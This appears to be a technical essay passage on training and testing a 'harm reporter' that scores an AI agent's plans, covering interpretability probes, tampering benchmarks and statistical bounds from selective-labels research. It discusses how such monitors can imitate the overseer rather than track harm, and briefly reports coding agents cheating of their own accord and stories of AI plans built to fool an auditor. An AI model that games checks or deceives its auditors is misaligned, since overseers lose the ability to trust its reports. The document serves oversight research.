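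Lu built a correctness probe by subtracting the average internal state for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. The labels were accurate and did not depend on the model's opinions. Lu fitted the probe on one subject and tested it on the other, which gave eight tests across the four models. In all eight, the probe tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers the model rejected (AUROC for this reversed order was 0.567 to 0.874). Overall accuracy would have hidden this because correctness and self-judgment usually agree.

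Lu then separated the probe into one direction associated with the model's opinion and another associated with correctness. On the conflicting cases, the first identified the model's opinion in all eight tests (0.572 to 0.928), while the second tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones in all eight (0.167 to 0.441). The difference persisted when Lu controlled for answer length and the probability the model assigned to its answer.

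Training on true labels therefore did not stop this probe from following an opinion that correlated with them. However, the probe was a difference between averages, which picks up everything correlated with correctness, and a probe fitted to minimize errors might do better. Lu also selected confident disagreements, which may be rare in ordinary use. When a harm reporter is trained only on approved plans, the overseer's verdict never varies, so it cannot correlate with harm. The closer parallel is a feature that approved harmful plans happen to share.

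### Benchmarks with known truth

Researchers have built other sets of cases in which the recorded label differs from the truth. Most of the early ones test for an evaluation simulator rather than a verdict reporter, because nobody in them approves or rejects anything.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the imaginary diamond vault into short Python programs. In each program, one part protects a diamond object and another tries to steal it. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In some programs, the diamond disappears while other code makes all three measurements look normal. A language model learns to predict the measurements, and the paper then tests whether detectors can use the model to determine if the diamond is still there.

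The detectors can learn from a trusted set of simple programs, where the measurements are always right, and from a larger set where the measurements may be wrong. The benchmark scores how often a detector gives a higher rank to a program that really kept the diamond than to one that only appears to have kept it. A consequence reporter would score 1, while a pure evaluation simulator would score about 0.5 because the measurements look equally good in both cases.

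Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, but none did on a dataset about whether computer code is correct. The dataset closest to a harm reporter's task consists of stories in which an AI system describes a plan to earn money or, sometimes, to fool the auditor instead. A probe fitted on the trusted stories scored below 0.5 on the others. No plan in these stories was carried out, and GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's likely findings and the truth, so the test compares two predictions by a language model.

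One of the more successful techniques was to train a probe to recognize cases where measurements disagree. If the vault's description shows a diamond but the hardness measurement is wrong, something has interfered with at least one of them. The server team could train a probe to recognize plans after which the dashboard looks normal but the file count has dropped. Roger and colleagues note that nothing in their data was trying to evade detection. The coding agents in the 2026 *HACKTRACE* study did cheat of their own accord, so that dataset is a more realistic test.

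Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, changed the model instead of the measurements, training 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. For example, a model checking addition would accept a sum whose first digit was one too high if the prompt named Bob. The researchers fitted probes on Alice's easy questions, where the model's answer matches the truth, and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

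The best method reached an average AUROC of 0.79 for the truth. A probe that had learned Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one with true labels and no change of context scored 0.87. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's answer. These results are more encouraging than Jayabahu's final-layer result from training on allies alone, and the choice of layer probably explains part of the difference.

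Canavan and colleagues also tested their methods on detecting malicious sequences of shell commands. These experiments are a closer match to approved-only data, because in some of them 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, as they would be if a very effective overseer had filtered them. No method was reliable here either.

### Decoding the verdict is not enough

A seemingly simpler test is to look for the overseer's verdict inside the system by training a second probe to predict approval or rejection from X. A high AUROC would seem to show that the harm reporter has access to the verdict and probably uses it.

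Access doesn't imply use, however. In the toy reporter, *alarm* is 1 for exactly the plans that the overseer rejects, so a probe could decode the verdict perfectly. But when the reporter's weight on *alarm* is 0, changing *alarm* has no effect on its score. More generally, if v is a direction in X that predicts rejection, moving X by an amount t along v changes the log-odds of a linear reporter's score by

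t · (w·v)

If w·v is zero, the direction v has no influence on the reporter, however well it predicts the overseer's verdict. A nonzero value doesn't prove that the reporter imitates the overseer. If the overseer is competent, a direction that predicts rejection also predicts harm, so a reporter that tracks consequences should respond to it too. Paired plans are a better test because the tester can change what the overseer dislikes while keeping the consequences the same.

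Language models can also contain information that they don't use in their answers. In Mallen and colleagues' models, a probe trained on true labels recovered the correct answer from the final layer almost as well in Bob's contexts (0.862), where the models gave wrong answers, as in Alice's (0.867).

To test whether a model uses what a probe detects, Jayabahu pushed the model's internal state along the direction the probe had found. In a Gemma model trained to deceive rivals, one direction identified the secret bit perfectly, but pushing along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In another model, a stronger push did change many answers. However, a very large push can move the state somewhere it would never go in normal operation, so a resulting change in output is weak evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

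### Test cases that look like test cases

Every test that uses constructed plans is weakened by the possibility that those plans are recognizable as constructed. For example, Mallen and colleagues also trained detectors to flag when a quirky model was in its error-prone state, and these reached an average AUROC of up to 0.95. But every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every abnormal one "Bob", so a detector could succeed by detecting an unfamiliar name.

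Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 names of each type and used different ones for fitting and testing the detectors. On Mistral 7B, this improved detection on only one dataset and often made it much worse. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

In the same study, a leading detector on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.766 on questions where the two kinds of character would get different answers, and 0.806 where they would get the same one. It was therefore detecting something about the context or the method of answering rather than wrong answers themselves. A harm reporter could similarly learn to associate a certain style of file name with plans that testers label harmful.

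A simple precaution is to check whether a crude classifier can pass the test. Wang and colleagues trained one on counts of words and short phrases, with no access to a language model's internal state. It classified harmful and ordinary prompts with 84% to 100% accuracy, close to the probes' results, so high accuracy on those prompts was not evidence that a probe had learned the concept of harm. If word counts separate the harmful plans from the harmless ones in a test set, the test needs better pairs. The same classifier can check whether test plans can be told apart from the agent's ordinary plans. The edits should not all come from a single model, because the reporter might respond to that model's style.

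Testing on a copy of the servers can make a consequence reporter appear to fail. Wiping a copy harms no customers, so if the world model represents that the plan will run on a copy, it may correctly predict that no real data will disappear. The reporter will then correctly give the plan a low harm score, but the tester would count this as a missed harm. The tester can avoid this mistake by defining the harm as data loss on whichever system the plan runs on and training the reporter with that definition.

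A reporter that fails a well-built test has a specific fault, but passing is weaker evidence because testers can only use plans whose consequences they can establish, and an evaluation simulator that predicts what careful testers would find also passes on those plans. Even if a reporter passes 30 independent pairs without a mistake, its true failure rate on similar pairs could be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Plans that a planner finds by searching for low harm scores may not resemble the tested pairs at all.

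## How can harm among rejected plans be measured or bounded?

In the running example, the server team has outcomes for 700 approved plans, 70 of which destroyed customer data, and none for the 300 rejected plans. If no rejected plan would have caused harm, the overall harm rate is 70 in 1,000, or 7%. If all of them would have caused harm, it is 370 in 1,000, or 37%. Without further assumptions, any rate between the two fits the data. The width of that range, 30 percentage points, equals the share of plans that the overseer rejected, so watching more approved plans doesn't narrow it.

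The team may not need the overall rate, though. To predict what would happen if the harm reporter replaced the overseer, the only unknown outcomes it needs are those of plans that the overseer rejected and the reporter would clear. D'Amour explains that the width of the bound on such a comparison is proportional to the share of cases in that group. The reporter that reads only the link into live storage would clear all 300 rejected plans, so it could let through anywhere from 0 to 300 data losses. A reporter that also flags everything alarming would clear none of them, so it would let through no losses and block the same harmless plans as the overseer, however many there are.

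Bounds can also show which of two reporters is better without scoring either. If both give the same answers on the rejected plans, comparing them on the approved plans is enough. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* extends this kind of comparison to algorithms judged on accuracy in two groups of people and on fairness between them. When no possible set of missing outcomes could justify the current algorithm, the paper constructs a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

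### Running a random sample of rejected plans

The most direct way to learn about rejected plans is to run some of them on a copy of the servers. Suppose the team picks 30 of the 300 at random, and 18 destroy data on the copy. The estimated harm rate among rejected plans is then 60%. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 · √(0.6 · 0.4/30), or 17.5 percentage points, but it falls to about 17 because the sample includes a tenth of all the rejected plans. The rate is therefore roughly between 43% and 77%, which narrows the overall harm rate from 7–37% to about 20–30%. Halving the margin would require testing about 90 plans in total.

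Those 30 outcomes also reveal differences between reporters that looked identical on the 700 approved plans. The link reporter gives each of the 30 plans a score of 0.01, so it predicts 0.3 harms in total, but 18 occurred. The reporter that flags everything alarming predicts about 30. If the team then trains on the sample, it should count each plan ten times, because it drew one in ten.

The draw must be random. If engineers choose the rejected plans that seem safest to try, they will pick ones with a recent backup, and the sample will look safer than the other rejected plans. With a random draw, nothing the overseer knew can affect which plans get an outcome. Part of the sample is also worth holding back for testing. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) does this with consumer loans, and compares how models rank on accepted applicants with how they rank on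 an unbiased sample.

All this assumes that the copy behaves like the real system. Some losses might happen only under live traffic, which a copy lacks. If the copy reproduces 80% of real losses and produces no false ones, a true rate of 60% shows up as 48%. Dividing by 0.8 corrects the estimate, but only if the team knows that figure. To estimate it, the team could rerun the 70 harmful approved plans on the copy and count how many losses recur. But those losses all came from the same subtle fault, and a copy that reproduces it well may still get a full database wipe wrong. Because the check uses only approved plans, it has the same selection problem that the simulator was supposed to solve.

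If the team knows only that the copy gets at most 3 of the 30 plans wrong, the true number of harms in the sample is between 15 and 21. Adding the sampling error gives an overall rate of about 17% to 33%, which is still much narrower than 7% to 37%.

Some plans can't be simulated. If 60 of the 300 depend on another company's systems, their unknown outcomes widen the overall range by 6 percentage points. Other plans are too dangerous to try even on a copy, such as one that might spread malicious code beyond it. A small random sample is also nearly useless for bounding the rate of rare disasters, because showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 plan in 1,000 causes one takes about 3,000 runs without a disaster.

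### Reweighting the approved plans

Inverse-probability weighting gives more weight to approved plans of kinds the overseer rarely approves, and it needs no new runs. It works only if the overseer approves at least some plans of every kind and X contains everything relevant that the overseer knew.

Approving very few dangerous-looking plans is nearly as bad for estimating their harm rate as approving none. If the overseer approves 3 of 300 such plans, each approved plan counts 100 times, and the estimated harm rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

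The data also cannot show whether X contains everything relevant. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) makes this point about court cases that the losing side never appealed. If X leaves something out, weighting cannot help, as the electrocardiogram simulation showed.

### Strict and lenient overseers

A plan that one overseer rejects might have run under a different overseer. Suppose two overseers each receive 1,000 plans, assigned at random. The strict overseer is the one from the running example. The lenient one also approves the half of the dangerous-looking plans that seem safer.

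| | Approved | Harmful among approved | Possible overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict overseer | 700 | 70 | 7% to 37% |
| Lenient overseer | 850 | 130 | 13% to 28% |

Random assignment means the two streams of plans differ only by chance, so the narrower range applies to both. The harm rate among the 300 dangerous-looking plans must be between 20% and 70%.

It is tempting to go further. The lenient overseer approved 150 more plans and got 60 more harms, which suggests a harm rate of 40% for the extra plans. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when a ratio like this one gives the harm rate for all plans with the same X:

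P(Y=1 | X) = Cov(A·Y, Z | X) / Cov(A, Z | X)

Here Z records which overseer got the plan. With two overseers, the formula reduces to the extra harms divided by the extra approvals. The formula holds only if the overseers' disagreement about a plan is unrelated to how likely that plan is to cause harm. The example violates this condition because the lenient overseer approved the safer half of the dangerous-looking plans, whose true harm rate is 60%, not 40%. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for most uses and derive bounds for when it fails.

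Even the claim that the extra plans cause harm 40% of the time assumes that the lenient overseer approves everything the strict one would. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) notes that this assumption can fail when decision-makers differ in skill or preferences. Suppose the lenient overseer dislikes migrations and rejects 50 harmless ones that the strict overseer would approve, but approves 200 plans that the strict overseer would reject, instead of 150. The totals could still be 850 approvals and 130 harms, but the 60 extra harms would come from 200 plans, a rate of 30%.

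The choice of which overseer reviews a plan must also affect outcomes only through the decision to approve or reject it. *Leniency Designs* (2025) lists this as a basic requirement of such comparisons. If the lenient overseer also pays less attention while approved plans run, some of the extra harm comes from poor supervision.

#### Contraction and the bail results

*The Selective Labels Problem* uses differences in leniency to compare a model with human decision-makers, through a method called *contraction*. For the server agent it would work like this:

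1. Take the 850 plans that the lenient overseer approved, all of which have outcomes.
2. Have the reporter reject the 150 with the highest harm scores, leaving 700, the same number that the strict overseer approved.
3. Compare the harms among those 700 with the strict overseer's 70.

The link reporter would reject the 70 plans with a faulty link. It gives all other plans the same score, so it would pick 80 more to reject at random. About 54 harms would remain, so it beats the strict overseer. But the lenient overseer had already removed 120 of the 180 obvious harms. If the link reporter had screened all 1,000 plans alone and approved 700, about 135 of the approved plans would have destroyed data. Contraction can therefore show that a reporter would improve an existing review, but it can't show that the reporter could replace that review.

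The best-known results of this kind come from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day. The researchers trained a model on released defendants to predict "crime", which in the New York data means failing to appear in court.

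Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an additional 13.0% of defendants and reduced crime by 18.7%. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an additional 6.3%, or reduced crime by 32.9% by jailing an additional 13.0%. These comparisons need outcomes only for people whom lenient judges released.

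The more famous estimates require a further assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that the model could reduce crime by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 41.8% fewer people without increasing crime. Both policies release some defendants whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows what those defendants would have done. The researchers filled in their outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released, which assumes that judges had no relevant information missing from the records. They report qualitatively similar results under fairly extreme violations of that assumption. They also present evidence that the lenient judges were not especially good at screening out bad risks, which is the weakness that the link reporter exploits.

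#### Using two overseers at once

Contraction relies on the overseer with the highest approval rate. D'Amour shows that combining two overseers' records can bound the harm rate more tightly. This helps more when the overseers have different weaknesses than when they agree. Suppose one overseer approves 700 of 1,000 plans with 10 harms, and another approves 750 with 150 harms. The second overseer's records alone put the overall harm rate between 15% and 40%. But the first overseer's records contain 690 harmless plans, so at most 310 can be harmful, and the range narrows to between 15% and 31%.

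*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes a trial in which chance decides whether the human decision-maker sees an AI system's advice. For the server agent, the overseer would see the reporter's scores for a random half of the plans. Imagine these results:

| | Plans | Approved | Harmful approved | Harmless approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 1,000 | 700 | 70 | 630 |
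| Overseer with scores | 1,000 | 680 | 20 | 660 |

Nobody knows how many harmless plans the overseer rejected in either half, but the difference can be estimated. Both halves contain about the same number of harmless plans, so approving 30 more of them with the scores means wrongly rejecting about 30 fewer. The scores therefore reduced both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. The trial measures the scores' effect on a human overseer, but it gives only bounds for a reporter that works alone.

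### Verdicts and forecasts as labels

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using experts' decisions as labels where the experts agree. They first fit a model that predicts the human decision. They then label a case with the experts' verdict if the model predicts less than a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome. They leave out the other unlabeled cases and reweight the rest.

This is narrower than labelling every rejected plan harmful. The overseer approves half of all migrations, so migrations get no added labels and keep their correct score of 0.10. But the overseer rejects all 300 dangerous-looking plans, so all 300 get the label "harmful", including the 120 harmless ones. The reporter therefore learns to predict approval rather than harm for these plans, which have no outcomes to learn from.

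De-Arteaga and colleagues openly call the result a "hybrid target" and see some benefit in it, because a confident verdict may reflect harms that the recorded outcome leaves out. That may suit a child-abuse hotline, where call workers worry about more than whether a child is later removed from home. But if a harm reporter is supposed to predict data loss, its score would lose that meaning if it also included the overseer's other worries.

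It is unclear from these results whether the labels help. Adding them to the real hotline data left overall performance unchanged, since workers would confidently screen out few of the cases. They helped a lot in the altered data, but the researchers had altered it so that confident verdicts were always correct. It is safer to use the labels to flag possible errors. If a reporter gives low harm scores to plans that every overseer rejects, either the reporter or the overseers are wrong, and those plans should be the first ones tested in the simulator.

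The team could ask experts what they think a plan would do, rather than whether they would approve it. If an overseer rejects a plan over a 10% risk of harm, using the rejection as the harm label gives the plan a 1, while using a forecast gives it 0.1.

Shen and colleagues had forecasts of this kind for the comatose patients whose treatment had ended early. They trained models on the known outcomes and, where the outcome was unknown, penalized predictions that strayed from the experts' average forecast. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

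| Weight on expert forecasts | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Heavy | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

AUROC hardly changes across the three models, so a team that looked only at rankings would miss that the probabilities got much worse in the two models that used the forecasts. Of the patients with known outcomes, 68% recovered, and predicting 68% for every one of them would give a Brier score of 0.22, better than either of those two models. The forecasts were only part of the cause, because the same two models also counted each known failure to recover 8 or 32 times, which lowered their predictions for all patients.

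The engineers who forecast outcomes may also share the overseer's blind spots. Votes are a poor substitute for forecasts. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* compares nine ways of filling in missing court decisions, one of which turns a 5–2 vote by judges into a label of 0.71. If five of seven engineers expected a plan to cause data loss, that would not mean that 71% of such plans do.

### Borrowing facts from outside the data

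Another way to narrow the range is to limit how much rejected plans can differ from approved ones. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) assumes that, among plans with the same X, the odds of harm for rejected plans are between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for approved plans. It then derives the exact range of values that a predictor's average loss among its worst cases could take, given the data and Γ.

Γ has to be chosen on other grounds, and a value that looks cautious can be badly wrong. When the overseer approved only deletions with a tested backup, 2% of the approved deletions caused harm. Setting Γ = 5 caps the harm rate for rejected deletions at 9%, but the true rate was 50%, which requires Γ = 49. This method gives no bound for kinds of plan that the overseer never approves, because there are no odds to multiply by Γ.

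Mansouri also works out which missing outcomes would remove the most uncertainty per unit of cost. If the reporter scores a plan 0.5, its error will be the same whether the plan turns out harmful or harmless, so running that plan reveals little about the reporter's accuracy. Running a plan scored 0.01 reveals much more if its outcome is in doubt. In tests on loans with known repayments, Mansouri hid some outcomes and recovered about 16% of them. Choosing which to recover by this measure removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty at a fixed loss threshold, compared with 16% for a random choice. However, a targeted sample cannot replace a random one, because the harm rate among the chosen plans is not an estimate of the rate among the rest.

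Sometimes the overall rate of an outcome is already known. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, use such a rate in a Bayesian model of medical testing. In the model, a patient's risk depends on recorded features and on something that only the doctor sees. The chance of a test rises with risk but can also depend on other factors. To help narrow the model's estimates, they fix the overall rate of disease and assume that some features, such as height, affect testing only through risk.

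The researchers applied the model to 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About half had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among untested women. Without that constraint, the model's estimated cancer risk rose and then fell with age, contrary to medical evidence, but with it the estimated risk kept rising.

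Some of the untested women came back for a later visit, which allowed a partial check of the model's predictions. Among these women, 4.1% of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.6% of the fifth with the lowest. The AUROC was 0.63 for both tested and untested women, which is modest but close to that of established risk models.

If the server team knew that 25% of all plans were harmful, it could do the same arithmetic. Of the 250 harmful plans, 70 were approved, so the other 180 must be among the 300 rejected, which makes 60% of rejected plans harmful. But the team has no equivalent of the national statistics that cancer researchers use, because nobody publishes the share of a software agent's proposals that would destroy data. An error in the overall rate also causes a larger error in the estimate for rejected plans. If the team believes the overall rate is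 20%, it will conclude that 43% of rejected plans are harmful, and if it believes the rate is 30%, it will conclude that 77% are.

The second constraint treats the overseer's decisions as evidence about harm, so the model's predictions partly depend on the overseer's judgment. The model still predicts harm, but it assumes the overseer rejected plans mainly because they were risky. An overseer who rejects migrations out of dislike would mislead the model unless it accounts for that dislike.

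### What each method would cost the server team

Applied to the 300 rejected plans in the running example, of which 60% would cause harm, the methods give very different answers:

| Method | Harm rate for the rejected plans | What the reporter gains | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumptions | 0% to 100% | nothing | none |
| Random sample of 30 on a copy | 43% to 77% | simulated consequences | a faithful copy |
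| Inverse-probability weighting | no estimate | nothing | none |
| Adding the lenient overseer | 20% to 70% | real consequences for half of them | 60 more data losses per 1,000 proposals |
| Consistent verdicts as labels | 100% | the overseer's approval | 120 wrong labels |
| Expert forecasts as labels | whatever the experts believe | predicted consequences | expert time, shared blind spots |
| Known overall harm rate | 60% if the rate is right | a correct average | a statistic that rarely exists |

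The random sample and the lenient overseer both put consequences back into the reporter's training data. The lenient overseer does so by letting real harm happen, and still leaves the most alarming half of the rejected plans without outcomes. The bounds and the known harm rate help the team estimate how wrong the reporter might be, but they don't show which plans are harmful. Consistent verdicts are the easiest way to cover every plan, but they are the only method in the table that makes approval itself the target.

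For a team with a decent copy of its servers, the random sample is the obvious place to start. Without such a copy, the choice is harder, because every other way to observe consequences requires running plans that somebody thought unsafe.

### Exploring less as labels accumulate

Carrying out rejected plans is called exploration, and it can be expensive. The Spanish lender that approved 1,967 applications at random got an unbiased sample, but about 1,300 of those applicants defaulted, roughly 530 more than would have at its ordinary customers' default rate.

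Exploration can still be worthwhile when the same kind of plan recurs. For example, the reporter blocked the index rebuilds after 3 losses in the first 10 runs, although their true harm rate was 5%. If a successful rebuild is worth 1 unit and a data loss is worth −4, a run is worth 1 − 5p on average, where p is the harm rate, so the team breaks even at 20%.

If rebuilds cause harm 5% of the time, each run is worth 0.75 units, and blocking the next 1,000 gives up 750 units. If they cause harm 30% of the time, each run loses 0.5 units, so 20 trial runs lose 10 units. Assuming 20 runs are enough to settle the question, the trial is worthwhile even if the team thinks there is only a 2% chance that the harm rate is 5%.

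Each additional outcome is worth less as the team collects more, so Wei's optimal policy starts out lenient and tightens. The team should continue after 3 losses in 10 runs, because the estimated loss rate of 30% could easily be wrong, but stop after 300 losses in 1,000 runs, when the same estimate is more reliable. If plans fall into a limited number of recognizable kinds, each kind gets its own cutoff. Otherwise, Wei feeds a classifier's predictions into the same policy and resamples the data to estimate how uncertain those predictions are.

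This reasoning depends on the size of a single loss. If each loss is 10,000 units instead of 4, the 20 trial runs would lose about 60,000 units at a harm rate of 30%, far more than the 1,000 rebuilds could ever gain. Wiping the live customer database to learn what happens isn't sensible under any exploration policy.

The team can limit the damage from trial runs by taking a full backup before each one, and record as harm any loss that would have been permanent without the backup. It should still choose the trial plans at random from those the overseer rejected.
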